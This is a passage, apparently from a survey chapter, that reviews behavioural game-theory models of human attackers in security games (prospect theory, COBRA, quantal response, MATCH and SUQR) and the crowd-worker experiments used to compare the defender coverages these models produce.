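Because the rewards and penalties are fixed, BRPT can apply the value function to them in advance. The weighting function is curved and would make the program nonlinear, so BRPT approximates it with five straight segments and splits each target's coverage into five matching pieces. Extra integer variables make the pieces fill in order, so the solver cannot use a later segment with a more favorable slope before filling the earlier ones. BRPT treats 1 − x, the probability that the guard is absent, the same way. The result is a mixed-integer linear program that standard software can solve.

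The approximation is never off by more than 0.03, but an error that large in the weight of C's penalty would change C's prospect by 0.28, over five times the gap between A and B at the spread coverage. The approximation can therefore pick the wrong target when targets nearly tie.

RPT (Robust-PT) allows for some imprecision in the attacker's choice by assuming that the attacker may choose any target whose prospect is within ε of the best. It maximizes the defender's payoff at whichever of those targets is worst for the defender. Yang and colleagues set ε to 2.5, a quarter of the largest possible reward.

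In the example, all three targets tie at BRPT's coverage, so RPT would assume an attack on C. RPT's own coverage is about (0.434, 0.391, 0.175), which pushes C's prospect 2.5 below A's and guarantees the defender about −0.66 as long as the attacker stays within the margin. C's protection is close to the 0.18 it gets in the best coverage against the quantal attacker, but RPT treats an attack as possible on every target inside the margin and impossible on every target outside it, while quantal response lets the probability fall gradually. In tests with human players, coverages from BRPT and RPT generally earned the defender less than coverages based on quantal response.

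### Anchoring and COBRA

In prospect theory, the attacker gives the stated coverage a distorted weight. An attacker who has watched the guards only a few times may be wrong about the coverage itself. *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2010) models this mistake as anchoring. People who know nothing about a set of possible events tend to treat them as equally likely, and they adjust that estimate slowly as they see evidence.

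In their model, the attacker's estimate is a mixture of the true probability and a uniform one. For one guard and three targets, this gives

perceived coverage = α × 1/3 + (1 − α) × true coverage.

At α = 0 the attacker sees the true coverage, and at α = 1 the attacker thinks every target has the same protection, which would be 3/8 at each door with three guards and eight doors. The defender sets α by judgement, choosing a low value for an attacker who is likely to watch often and carefully and a high value for one who will see little. Pita and colleagues considered a model in which the attacker updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, but rejected it partly because psychological evidence favours anchoring and partly because the defender would need to know which days the attacker had watched.

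Probability weighting leaves a probability of 0 at 0, so an attacker still sees the unguarded target C as a sure gain, whereas anchoring makes C seem partly guarded. With α = 0.25, an anchoring attacker perceives the equilibrium coverage (0.6, 0.4, 0) as (0.53, 0.38, 0.08). An attacker who makes only this mistake underestimates the protection at A and attacks there, which the defender can exploit by moving more of the guard to A. When coverage is (0.644, 0.356, 0), the attacker sees A and B as equally good, and the defender gets 1.44 if the attack goes to A, compared with the 1 available against a perfectly rational attacker.

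COBRA (Combined Observability and Rationality Assumption) combines anchoring with near-optimal choice. It calculates the attacker's expected payoffs from the perceived coverage, assumes the attacker may pick any target within ε of the best, and maximizes the defender's true payoff at whichever of those targets is worst for the defender. It does not include loss aversion. With a simple mixture for anchoring, the problem is again a mixed-integer linear program, which is why Pita and colleagues chose it over a more complicated formula based on probability ratios.

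With α = 0 and ε = 0, COBRA gives the same result as the older method DOBSS. If ε is more than twice the attacker's largest possible gain or loss, every target counts as a possible choice and COBRA becomes maximin. In a zero-sum game without anchoring, ε makes no difference, because any mistake by the attacker can only help the defender.

With α = 0.25 and ε = 2.5, values that Yang and colleagues used for one of their games, COBRA's coverage in the example is (0.5, 0.5, 0). It leaves C unguarded because, to the anchored attacker, C appears 3 points worse than A. If α were 0, the program would put about 5 percent of the guard on C. So a method meant to protect against human error can remove protection from the most damaging target, which the prospect-theory attacker with the standard parameters would attack.

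### Drones, chips and attack graphs

Researchers have also applied prospect theory to engineering problems, often with a different weighting function proposed by the economist Drazen Prelec:

w(p) = exp[−(−ln p)^δ], with δ between 0 and 1.

At δ = 1 the person perceives probabilities correctly, and smaller values distort them more. The curve always crosses the true probability at 1/e, or about 0.37. At δ = 0.5, a 5 percent chance gets a weight of 18 percent and a 95 percent chance a weight of 80 percent.

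Saad, Sanjab and colleagues (2017), in *Hardware Trojan Detection Game*, use this function to model a manufacturer who may hide a malicious circuit in a chip and a buyer who can test for only some types of circuit. Their numerical example has four types, which cause damage of 1, 2, 4 and 12, and the buyer can test for two at a time. The manufacturer pays a fine of 8 if caught. Neither side sees the other's choice, and both misjudge the other's probabilities. With δ = 0.5 for both, the manufacturer uses the two least damaging types more often than a rational one would. Saad and colleagues chose the damage values as illustrations because no data on such attacks existed, and they assumed δ rather than estimating it from attackers' behaviour, so the result is not evidence that real chip saboteurs misjudge probabilities in this way.

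*A Game of Drones* (Sanjab, Saad and Başar, 2019) models an interdictor who chooses where to intercept a drone and an operator who then chooses its route. If the drone is lost, the operator starts again with a new one. The model covers both attacks on delivery drones and defences against hostile drones, so either player may be the malicious one. Each player uses its own target for the delivery time as a reference point and has its own parameters for weighing losses and probabilities. In simulations, these misjudgements mostly hurt the operator, whose deliveries took longer than planned. The results therefore bear on how a delivery company plans as much as on how attackers think.

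*Behavioral and Game-Theoretic Security Investments in Interdependent Systems Modeled by Attack Graphs* (2020) mainly studies the defender's misjudgement. An attack graph maps the steps an intruder can take from one part of a system to another. In this paper, the people investing in protection weight probabilities with Prelec's function. *Reward-Based Deception with Cognitive Bias* (2019) is closer to the security games above. It models a human adversary who moves from place to place and misweighs probabilities, and looks for an allocation of resources that will mislead the adversary.

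*Detecting Ambiguity Aversion in Cyberattack Behavior to Inform Cognitive Defense Strategies* (2025) points out that prospect-theory models of hackers require known gains, losses and probabilities, which a real intruder rarely has. It proposes ambiguity aversion, a preference for known odds over unknown ones, as a better starting point. This objection is strong against formulas that use a stated coverage probability, but weaker against prospect theory as a whole, because Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 version also covers events without stated probabilities.

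Evidence from people playing attackers can be hard to interpret too. *Bounded Reasoning* (2026) tests whether people playing against automated cyber defenders choose a target again more often after a success than after a failure. The study treats this pattern as consistent with prospect theory, but someone who simply repeats what worked last time would show it too. The study does not estimate loss aversion or probability weights.

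## How the models fared against human players

Quantal response, prospect theory and COBRA produce different coverages for the same game, so researchers can compare them by letting people attack each coverage and counting the defender's points. Most of these tests use an online game called "The Guards and the Treasure", which a group at the University of Southern California modelled on Los Angeles airport. Coverages based on quantal response usually earned the defender more than those based on perfect rationality or prospect theory, but a method that doesn't predict human errors later did better than quantal response.

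### The Guards and the Treasure

The screen shows eight gates, one for each airport terminal. Three of the gates have a guard behind them. For each gate, the player sees the probability that it is guarded, the reward for finding it unguarded and the penalty for getting caught. The player then opens one gate.

Yang and colleagues recruited players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They accepted only workers with more than 100 approved tasks and an approval rate above 95 percent. Each player got 50 cents plus a cent for every point. In the main experiment, people took 28 minutes on average to play 40 games and earned an average bonus of $1.45. Players learned their results only at the end, so they could not adjust their play to earlier results.

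The choice of payoff structures can determine the result of such a comparison, because in some games all the models produce nearly the same coverage. Yang and colleagues generated 1,000 random structures, with rewards from 1 to 10 and penalties from −1 to −10, and sorted them into four groups by features such as the ratio of rewards to penalties. After discarding structures that barely distinguished the models, they chose one from near the centre of each group. They added three structures from earlier research on COBRA, all of which belonged to the same group.

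*Improved Computational Models of Human Behavior in Security Games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2011) describes an early version of the experiment, which had 40 players and five coverages for each of the seven structures. The fitting experiment for the 2013 article also used five coverages per structure, and it produced the λ of 0.55 and the fitted prospect-theory parameters.

A different set of people then played the test games, which paired each structure with ten coverages. Maximin, DOBSS and COBRA each produced one. The two prospect-theory methods, BRPT and RPT, each produced two, one with the standard parameters and one with the fitted ones. BRQR, the best response to a quantal attacker, also produced two, with λ at 0.76 and 0.55, and a variant called QRRU produced the last. Yang and colleagues report between 80 and 91 players for each game.

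### Wins and ties

The table shows in how many of the seven structures each quantal coverage earned the defender significantly more (at the 5 percent level) than the coverage it was compared with. None of the other comparisons showed a significant difference.

| Rival | BRQR, λ = 0.76 | BRQR, λ = 0.55 | QRRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| DOBSS | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| COBRA | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| BRPT, standard parameters | 6 | 7 | 7 |
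| BRPT, fitted parameters | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| RPT, standard parameters | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| RPT, fitted parameters | 6 | 6 | 5 |

DOBSS tied in only one structure. The published choice shares for that structure are all multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests about 60 players instead of 80 or more, so a real difference would have been harder to detect. RPT with the standard parameters was the strongest rival. It did worse when its parameters were fitted to data from the same game, perhaps because the fitting procedure counted only how often the model predicted the right gate.

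One of the seven structures shows how the rational coverage fails. DOBSS computed the coverages below, and 90 people attacked them.

| Gate | Attacker's reward, penalty | Coverage | Attacker's expected payoff | Defender's expected payoff | Players who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9, −10 | 0.42 | 1.0 | −4.5 | 13% |
| 2 | 8, −1 | 0.78 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 11% |
| 3 | 2, −10 | 0.08 | 1.0 | −3.9 | 4% |
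| 4 | 9, −8 | 0.47 | 1.0 | 3.7 | 3% |
| 5 | 10, −4 | 0.64 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 16% |
| 6 | 1, −10 | 0 | 1.0 | −6.0 | 8% |
| 7 | 10, −5 | 0.60 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 18% |
| 8 | 1, −3 | 0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 27% |

All eight gates are worth about one point to the attacker. The standard theory assumes that attackers break ties in the defender's favour, so it predicts that everyone will choose gate 2 and that the defender will earn 5.8. Only 11 percent of players chose gate 2, and the defender earned about −0.2, no better than maximin would have guaranteed. BRQR's coverage with λ = 0.55 earned about 1.4 with the same payoffs.

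The most popular choice was gate 8, an unguarded gate with a certain reward of one point, much like target C in the three-target example. Gate 6 offered the same reward, yet 24 people chose gate 8 and only 7 chose gate 6. For the attacker, the gates differed only in their penalties, which nobody could incur because both gates were unguarded. Perfect rationality, quantal response and prospect theory all treat the two gates as identical.

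Anchoring could explain the difference, since a player who half suspects a guard at every gate would fear the larger penalty. Players might also look at the penalty without checking whether it applies. The gate's position on the screen may matter too, and *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2019) lists it among the influences missing from models of similar data. In another of Yang and colleagues' structures, however, two unguarded gates had the same reward and the same penalty, and players chose them about equally often, 13 and 15 times out of 88.

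### Why quantal response did better

Yang and colleagues also measured how well each model predicted the players' choices in the 70 test games. One measure counts the players who chose a gate other than the one with the highest predicted probability. Another is the distance between the predicted and observed shares of attacks on the eight gates, calculated as the square root of the summed squared differences. This distance ranges from 0, for a perfect prediction, to 1.41.

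| Model | Players who did not choose the predicted gate | Distance from the observed shares |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | 67% | 0.76 |
| Prospect theory, standard or fitted | 71% | 0.81 |
| Quantal response, λ = 0.76 | 67% | 0.23 |
| Quantal response, λ = 0.55 | 67% | 0.22 |
| QRRU | 65% | 0.21 |

Quantal response and perfect rationality are equally accurate at predicting which single gate a player will choose, because both predict the gate with the highest expected payoff. The logit rule gives that gate the highest probability, and a rational attacker always chooses it. Both models are correct about a third of the time, compared with an eighth of the time for a random guess.

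Quantal response is better at predicting where the other two thirds of the attacks go. Perfect rationality and prospect theory predict that every attack will be on one gate, so they score badly whenever choices spread out. In the DOBSS game above, perfect rationality is 0.97 away from the observed shares. Quantal response predicts about an eighth of the attacks at each gate and is 0.20 away, even though the actual shares ranged from 3 to 27 percent.

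Much of this advantage comes from predicting that players spread their choices across the gates. For the choice shares that Yang and colleagues publish, guessing that all eight gates are equally popular gives an average distance of about 0.34. This accounts for more than three quarters of the improvement from 0.76 to 0.22, and the rest comes from the logit rule's preference for better gates. On a third measure, based on the probability that each model gave to the gate each player chose, the models score almost the same. Quantal response scores 0.79 or 0.81, depending on λ, and perfect rationality scores 0.81.

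Predicting the spread is still useful to a defender, because the worst losses come from occasional attacks on badly guarded gates. COBRA and RPT also allow for such attacks, but only on gates within a fixed margin of the best. About 35 percent of choices fell outside COBRA's margin, and about half fell outside RPT's. In the structure above, COBRA left gate 6 unguarded because its assumptions ruled out an attack there. Thirteen of the 90 players attacked it, and the defender lost 6 points each time.

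### Extra weight on the least-covered gate

Yang and colleagues suspected that people are drawn to the gate with the lowest coverage, even when its reward is small. QRRU (Quantal Response with Rank-related expected Utility) adds this attraction to the logit rule by multiplying the weight of the least-covered gate by exp(λ_s). A second parameter, λ_u, replaces the ordinary λ. Fitting the model to the choices of 80 people gave λ_u = 0.6 and λ_s = 0.77, so having the lowest coverage multiplies the odds that a gate is chosen by about 2.2.

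QRRU and BRQR performed about equally well on the original seven structures, so Yang and colleagues searched their 1,000 random structures for ones where the two methods differed most. They chose two in which BRQR's least-covered gate carried a large penalty for the defender and two in which that penalty was small. Eighty people then played against the coverages from QRRU and the two versions of BRQR.

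QRRU did significantly better than BRQR in both structures with a large penalty, and the methods tied in the other two. In one of the structures where QRRU did better, BRQR with λ = 0.76 gave gate 3 a coverage of only 0.13. An attack there was worth about 0.4 points to the attacker, compared with 3.6 at the best gate, so the logit rule predicts that fewer than 4 percent of attackers will choose it. In the experiment 12 percent did, and the defender lost an average of 7.7 points on each of these attacks.

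QRRU raised the coverage of gate 3 to 0.35, and nobody attacked it. Gate 1 then had the least coverage, and 73 percent of players chose it. The defender's expected payoff there was slightly positive, so players' preference for the least-covered gate in effect helped the defender. These structures came from the extreme end of the sample, though, so the experiment shows when the extra weight matters but not how often.

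### MATCH: limiting the damage without predicting mistakes

A defender can also prepare for mistakes without estimating how likely they are. In 2012, Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, proposed MATCH, a method that assumes the attacker will choose the best target but limits what the defender can lose if that assumption is wrong. Write U for the attacker's expected payoff and V for the defender's. For every target i that still has some chance of being unguarded, MATCH requires

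V_best − V_i ≤ β × (U_best − U_i).

An attacker who gives up 2 points by choosing a worse target can therefore reduce the defender's payoff by at most 2β points. Within these limits, MATCH maximizes the defender's payoff against a best response. If β is large enough, the limits have no effect except at ties, and the result is the strong Stackelberg equilibrium. At β = 0, MATCH gives the same worst-case guarantee as maximin. Pita and colleagues set β to 1, so that the defender never loses more from an attacker's mistake than the attacker does.

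In the three-target example, MATCH with β = 1 gives a coverage of about (0.42, 0.23, 0.35). The defender expects −0.80 if the attacker chooses A. If the attacker chooses C instead, both players' expected payoffs fall by 5.0 points. The best coverage against a quantal attacker with λ = 0.76 gives C only about half as much protection as MATCH does. If λ is in fact 0.76, the defender expects −1.15 with MATCH and −0.83 with the quantal coverage. But if λ is 0.2, the defender expects −1.94 with MATCH and −2.14 with the quantal coverage, so MATCH limits the defender's losses when attackers are less accurate than assumed.

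Pita and colleagues tested it against BRQR in the eight-gate game on 100 new payoff structures. They generated 1,000 structures in which the attacker's and defender's payoffs ranged from uncorrelated to strongly opposed, and selected 100 that covered the whole range of disagreement between the two methods. Between 25 and 42 people played each structure. To catch careless players, they included two games with an obviously best gate and removed anyone who did not choose it.

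MATCH significantly outperformed BRQR in 42 of the 100 structures, BRQR outperformed MATCH in 6, and the other 52 were ties. On the four structures that Yang and colleagues had drawn from their random sample, MATCH won two and tied two. Pita and colleagues had set λ at 0.75 and had not tuned β. They also ran a standard statistical test, which rejected BRQR's predicted distribution of attacks in 83 of the structures.

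A badly chosen λ could explain this failure, so Pita and colleagues estimated a separate λ for each of 15 structures and ran those games again with 41 people. MATCH won 8 and tied 7, and the test rejected the quantal prediction in all 15. The estimates of λ ranged from 0.01 to 1.39. Samples of this size give only rough estimates, but such a wide range suggests that no single λ describes these players across games, which is a serious problem for the logit rule. However, the second round was unfavourable to BRQR because all 15 structures came from the 42 MATCH had already won.

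The result shows that a cautious rule can do better than a model with the wrong utility function, not that modelling attackers is useless. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues soon beat MATCH by changing the utility function in the quantal response model (*Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, 2013).

### What the game leaves out

Yang and colleagues paid one cent per point, so the best reward and the worst penalty differed by 20 cents. Pita and colleagues paid 15 cents per point, but only for a small random sample of each person's games. Their 15 estimates of λ average 0.57, almost the same as the 0.55 that Yang and colleagues found. This is weak evidence because the structures differed, but it doesn't suggest that somewhat higher pay makes people much more accurate. The stakes in both experiments were far lower than those of an attack that could end in prison or death.

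Players also have to attack, and must choose from a fixed list of actions, whereas a real attacker can decide not to attack, wait for a better day or try something not on the list. Pita (2012), in *The Human Element*, counts the fixed list among the assumptions most likely to fail against real adversaries, who can invent new methods.

The game also displays the exact coverage of every gate. People usually distort odds that are given to them in writing, so the display should have suited prospect theory, and the theory's poor results are hard to blame on the format. Games with this display cannot show how people act when they must work out the coverage themselves. Pita, Yang and colleagues tested this in *Toward Addressing Human Behavior with Observational Uncertainty in Security Games* (2011) by showing players only five past placements of the three guards. The fitted λ fell to 0.12. At that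 value, a one-point advantage makes a gate only 13 percent more likely to be chosen, compared with 73 percent at 0.55.

That low value reflects both careless choices and mistaken beliefs about the guards. When Pita and colleagues added anchoring to the model, the best λ rose to as much as 0.25. Using the uncorrected value could also be dangerous. In one structure, BRQR with λ = 0.12 gave a gate with a reward of 9 a coverage of only 0.15, and half of the 18 players attacked it. With so few players, none of the differences between methods was statistically significant.

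The most common objection is that Mechanical Turk workers are not terrorists. In *Human Adversaries in Security Games*, Yang (2014) replies that experiments with terrorists are rarely possible and that studies of terrorists find them psychologically normal. Yang also argues that many other offenders, such as fare dodgers and villagers who hunt illegally, resemble the general population even more closely. But the same studies describe terrorists as careful planners, which weakens the comparison with Mechanical Turk workers, because a normal person who plans an attack for months may make fewer mistakes than one who spends less than a minute on each game.

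Nguyen and colleagues tested part of this objection by giving the game to 27 current and former members of an Israeli intelligence unit. Their λ was 0.91, compared with 0.77 for Mechanical Turk workers on the same games. The experts were therefore about 2.5 times as likely to choose a gate as one worth a point less, and the workers about 2.2 times as likely. The experts were still far from perfectly rational, and a coverage based on a quantal model beat DOBSS significantly in 19 of 22 structures. This makes it less likely that only crowd workers depart from perfect rationality, although the experts played the same short game with the same visible probabilities.

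Researchers still rely on crowd workers. *Bounded Reasoning* recruited Mechanical Turk workers with jobs in software and IT services to defend a simulated network. Their backgrounds are closer to the setting, but the paper warns that 40 rounds cannot replace a long-term study of a working security team. Yang and colleagues accept a similar limit on their results. They suggest that a security agency start with the laboratory parameters, or close to the standard equilibrium, and adjust as it gathers data on its own attackers.

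## Subjective utility: attackers who weigh a few visible features

MATCH's success against quantal response raised the question of whether attackers were worth modelling at all. *Modeling Human Adversary Decision Making in Security Games* (Nguyen, Pita and colleagues, 2013) suggested that quantal response might be right to assume that people choose with some randomness, and wrong only in assuming that expected payoff guides their choices.

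In a longer paper the same year, Nguyen and colleagues kept the logit rule but replaced expected payoff with subjective utility, a weighted sum of what an attacker can see about a target:

S = w1 × coverage + w2 × reward + w3 × penalty.

The probability of an attack on a target is then proportional to exp(S). This model is called subjective utility quantal response, or SUQR. It needs no separate λ, because larger weights already concentrate attacks on the targets with the highest S.

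### What the weights mean

Nguyen and colleagues estimated the weights from 33 people who played ten games with eight gates each. The games used five payoff structures, each with one coverage from MATCH and one from BRQR. The log-likelihood is concave, as it is for λ, so there is a single best set of weights: −9.85 for coverage, 0.37 for reward and 0.15 for penalty.

With these weights, adding ten percentage points of coverage to a target cuts the odds of an attack on it, relative to any other target, by 63 percent. Adding one point of reward raises the odds by 45 percent, and making the penalty one point milder raises them by 16 percent. About 2.7 extra points of reward offset ten extra percentage points of coverage.

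In the three-target example, the equilibrium coverage (0.6, 0.4, 0) now looks disastrous.

| Target | Coverage | Reward, penalty | S | Attacks under SUQR | Attacks under quantal response (λ = 0.76) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 9, −3 | −3.03 | 6% | 39% |
| B | 0.4 | 5, −3 | −2.54 | 10% | 39% |
| C | 0 | 1, −5 | −0.38 | 84% | 21% |

The defender's expected payoff is −8.43, compared with −1.98 against the quantal attacker. The best coverage against the SUQR attacker is about (0.41, 0.27, 0.32), which gives an expected payoff of −1.36. Nguyen and colleagues' SU-BRQR algorithm searches for this coverage from many starting points, as BRQR does.

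Against the SUQR attacker, MATCH's coverage for the same example assigns 0.35 to C and yields −1.42. The best coverage against the quantal attacker assigns only 0.18 to C and yields −2.61 against the SUQR attacker. If people behave roughly as SUQR predicts, MATCH may have beaten BRQR partly because its cautious coverage happened to put guards where these attackers go.

### Adding a probability to a payoff

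By the standards of decision theory, SUQR's weighted sum looks like a mistake. Coverage should multiply the payoffs, because it determines how likely the attacker is to receive each one. Ten extra percentage points of coverage lower the attacker's expected payoff by 0.2 if the reward is 1 and the penalty is −1, and by 2 if they are 10 and −10. In SUQR, they lower the attacker's subjective utility by the same amount in both cases. The sum also includes the reward at a target where the attacker is certain to be caught, and the penalty at a target with no guard.

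People seem to make that last mistake. In the DOBSS game with eight gates, the unguarded gates 6 and 8 differed only in their penalties, yet players preferred gate 8, which had the milder penalty. SUQR predicts that gate 8 will be 2.9 times as popular as gate 6, and the observed ratio was 3.4.

A sum might also work for a statistical reason. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reviewed cases in which crude weighted sums predicted outcomes better than experts did. Such sums do well when each feature either always raises or always lowers the outcome, whatever the values of the others. Coverage, reward and penalty nearly always meet this condition. In one experiment Dawes describes, researchers gave each of a set of ellipses a value by multiplying its size, eccentricity and greyness in pairs and adding the products. A plain sum of the three features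 correlated 0.97 with that value.

A similar approximation works in the security game. Near a typical gate, with a reward of 5.5, a penalty of −5.5 and a coverage of 3/8, expected payoff falls by 11 for each unit of coverage, rises by 0.625 for each point of reward and rises by 0.375 for each point by which the penalty gets milder. Multiplying by a λ of 0.76 gives weights of about −8.4, 0.48 and 0.29. The fitted weights have the same signs and similar sizes, but the coverage weight is larger in magnitude and the payoff weights are smaller, especially the one on the penalty. For ordinary gates, SUQR therefore resembles quantal response with a somewhat stronger aversion to guards.

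The approximation is so close that we can't infer from a good fit whether people actually add up weighted features. Dawes makes the same point about linear models of experts, which can reproduce a judgement without describing the mental process behind it.

*Clarifying the role of an unavailable distractor in human multiattribute choice* (Cao, Tsetsos and Zhang, 2022) provides more direct evidence from a reanalysis of quick choices by 144 people between pairs of gambles. For example, one pair might offer £1 with probability 0.9 or 0.8, and another £0.50 with probability 0.5 or 0.3. The expected payoffs differ by 10 pence in both pairs, so someone who multiplies probability by reward should find them equally hard, while someone who adds the two should find the second pair easier because its probabilities are further apart. Across the experiments, accuracy followed the additive pattern. Cao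 and colleagues warn that this may not hold for every kind of risky choice. Their participants saw coloured, slanted bars and had little time, whereas players in the security game read numbers and could take as long as they liked.

### What the test of fit shows

To compare predictions, Nguyen and colleagues turned to the 100 payoff structures from the main MATCH experiment. For each structure they ran a chi-squared test, which checks whether the choices differ from a model's prediction by more than chance would explain. If N people play and the model gives gate i a probability of q_i, the test adds up

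(N_i − N × q_i)² / (N × q_i)

over all the gates, where N_i is the number who chose gate i. With eight gates and a model fixed in advance, a total above about 14.1 leads to rejection at the 5 percent level.

| Model | Structures in which the test did not reject it |
|---|---|
| Quantal response, λ = 0.76 | 8% |
| SUQR, coverage and the attacker's payoffs | 51% |
| SUQR, with the defender's payoffs added | 44% |

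A model that was exactly right would survive in about 95 percent of structures, so SUQR is also wrong in many of them. Surviving doesn't prove that a model is right, because only 25 to 42 people played each structure. Suppose a model predicts that 40 players will split evenly over eight gates, and the actual numbers are 9, 8, 5, 5, 4, 4, 3 and 2. The total is 8, so the model survives comfortably even though the most popular gate drew over four times as many players as the least popular.

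The test is harsh, however, when a model gives a low probability to a gate that several players choose. If a model gives a gate a 1 percent chance and 3 of 40 players choose it, that gate alone adds 16.9 to the test statistic, enough for the model to fail. A common rule of thumb, given in *Chi-square goodness-of-fit test* in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, is to have at least five observations in every category. Here the average was between three and just over five per gate, so many gates must have fallen short unless the researchers merged some.

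Details like these may explain why Pita and colleagues, using almost the same λ on the same 100 structures, could not reject quantal response in 17 of them, rather than 8. SUQR still leads by a wide margin, but it had an advantage because its weights came from games in the same series, while quantal response's λ of 0.76 came from older experiments. A better λ would probably not have closed the gap, since the test still rejected quantal response when Pita and colleagues refitted λ for individual structures.

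A defender also cares more about some gates than others, which the chi-squared test ignores. *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* compares a model trained to predict attacks with one trained directly to raise the defender's payoff. On data from Nguyen and colleagues' players, the second model's predictions scored 2 to 20 percent worse, but its coverages usually earned the defender more. In simulations, its errors fell mostly on targets that contributed little to the defender's payoff. The paper did not test the new coverages on people. Its comparison used attack probabilities estimated from the players' earlier choices, and the estimates assumed SUQR's form.

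### The contests with MATCH

Nguyen and colleagues then tested the coverages that the methods produced. Their experiments involved 547 people and 11,102 games in all. They generated random payoff structures and picked 22 in which the competing methods produced clearly different coverages, so the results don't measure how often the choice of method matters. Each row of the table counts the structures in which one method earned the defender significantly more than the other.

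| Players and game | SU-BRQR wins | Draws | MATCH wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, 8 targets | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 targets | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Crowd workers, 24 targets, original weights | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Crowd workers, 24 targets, refitted weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The first row reverses the earlier result, in which MATCH beat BRQR 42 to 6. BRQR and SU-BRQR both respond to a predicted distribution of attacks and differ mainly in their utility function, so the reversal supports the suggestion that expected payoff was the weak part of the quantal model.

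MATCH used no data about the players, though, which put it at a disadvantage, so Nguyen and colleagues built three improved versions. SU-MATCH measures the attacker's loss from a mistake in subjective utility instead of expected payoff. MATCHBeta keeps expected payoff but tries 100 values of β, the limit on the defender's loss relative to the attacker's, and picks the one that does best against a simulated SUQR attacker. SU-MATCHBeta makes both changes.

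| Version of MATCH | Wins and losses against original MATCH | Wins and losses against SU-BRQR |
|---|---|---|
| SU-MATCH | 11–3 | 2–8 |
| MATCHBeta | 6–1 | 2–8 |
| SU-MATCHBeta | 8–1 | 3–5 |

The rest of the 22 structures were draws. SU-BRQR's lead over the version with both changes is so small that it could be luck. So most of the benefit seems to come from knowing what attracts attackers, and a defender can use that knowledge either to predict attacks or to limit the damage from unexpected ones. Nguyen and colleagues still prefer SU-BRQR, partly because trying many values of β takes a long time in large games.

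The 27 intelligence experts had a higher λ (0.91) than the crowd workers and a higher average expected payoff in 34 of 44 games. SU-BRQR still earned more than DOBSS against the experts in all 22 structures, though the difference was not significant in three of them.

Against the experts, however, SU-BRQR mostly lost its lead over MATCH. The smaller sample made statistically significant wins rarer, but that doesn't fully explain the change, because SU-BRQR also had the higher average in only 11 of 22 structures, compared with 16 of 22 against the crowd workers. Its weights came from crowd workers and may have been wrong for the experts.

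### Carrying weights from one game to another

Nguyen and colleagues refitted the weights to the experts' choices and separately to 388 choices by crowd workers in games with 24 targets and nine guards. The last column of the table shows the result of applying each set of weights to the equilibrium coverage in the three-target example.

| Data | Coverage | Reward | Penalty | Predicted attacks on C |
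|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, 8 targets | −9.85 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 84% |
| Experts, 8 targets | −11.0 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 70% |
| Crowd workers, 24 targets | −15.29 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 95% |

Nguyen and colleagues note that the three features keep the same order of importance. But the experts gave the penalty about twice as much weight, relative to coverage, as the crowd workers did. The experts' weights are close to the −10.0, 0.57 and 0.34 that the straight-line approximation gives for a λ of 0.91, so the experts may have come closer to weighing the expected payoffs properly.

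All three weights grew in the larger game, possibly because people faced with 24 targets ignore most of them. The logit rule gives every target some chance of being attacked, so the weights must be larger to match players who never consider the bad ones. Refitting modestly improved SU-BRQR's record against MATCH, from 8 wins and 3 losses to 11 wins and 1 loss. Nguyen and colleagues had too little access to the experts to run a similar second round with them.

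C would be the most popular target under all three sets, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The crowd workers' original weights were fitted to games in which MATCH and BRQR chose the coverage. Both methods put guards on C in the three-target example, so the training games probably contained few unguarded gates. Predicting attacks on an unguarded gate then means extrapolating beyond most of the data.

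The DOBSS game with two unguarded gates gives a rough check. SUQR with the original weights predicts that 72 percent of players will choose gate 6 or gate 8, and quantal response predicts about 25 percent. The observed share was 34 percent. SUQR explains why gate 8 was more popular than gate 6, but across all eight gates its predictions are further from the observed shares than those of quantal response (a distance of 0.38 compared with 0.20). This is one game with 90 players, but it is a reason not to take the 84 percent literally.

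Part of the excess comes from the straight-line approximation. At C, where coverage is 0 and the reward is only 1, the approximation gives an expected payoff of 2.9 instead of the true 1, because it gives the removal of a guard the same value at a poor target as at an average one. With a λ of 0.76, that error alone raises the predicted share of attacks on C from 21 to 52 percent. The rest of the excess comes from the fitted weights, which put more emphasis on coverage.

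A defender in the example should still put some of the guard on C, as both models recommend, but how much depends on weights that nobody has measured for that game. The later paper *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning* assumes that the coverage weight, once estimated, holds in every game against the same attacker, and learns only how target features affect the choice. For the human data, it uses a coverage weight of −8.23, from Nguyen and colleagues' five-feature version, in games with 8 targets and in games with 24. The refitted three-feature weight for 24 targets was almost twice as large. De Nittis and Trovò report that in later experiments with repeated attacks the fitted coverage weight was positive, as if attackers preferred better-guarded targets.

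### Nine models on the same choices

SUQR is only one way to combine the numbers on the screen. Cui and John (2014), in *Empirical Comparisons of Descriptive Multi-objective Adversary Models in Stackelberg Security Games*, fitted nine models to data from three experiments with the guards-and-treasure game, covering 1,049 people and almost 29,000 choices. All nine used the logit rule but differed in what the attacker tries to maximize. They scored the models by the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and applies a small penalty for each extra parameter.

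These scores are easier to read when converted to the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that a model gave to the gate a player chose. Random guessing would give 12.5 percent.

| What guides the attacker | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff | 16% | 16% | 14% |
| Expected payoff, with a bonus for the least-covered gate | 16% | 21% | 20% |
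| Coverage and own payoffs (SUQR) | 17% | 20% | 23% |
| Coverage and both players' payoffs | 17% | 27% | 27% |

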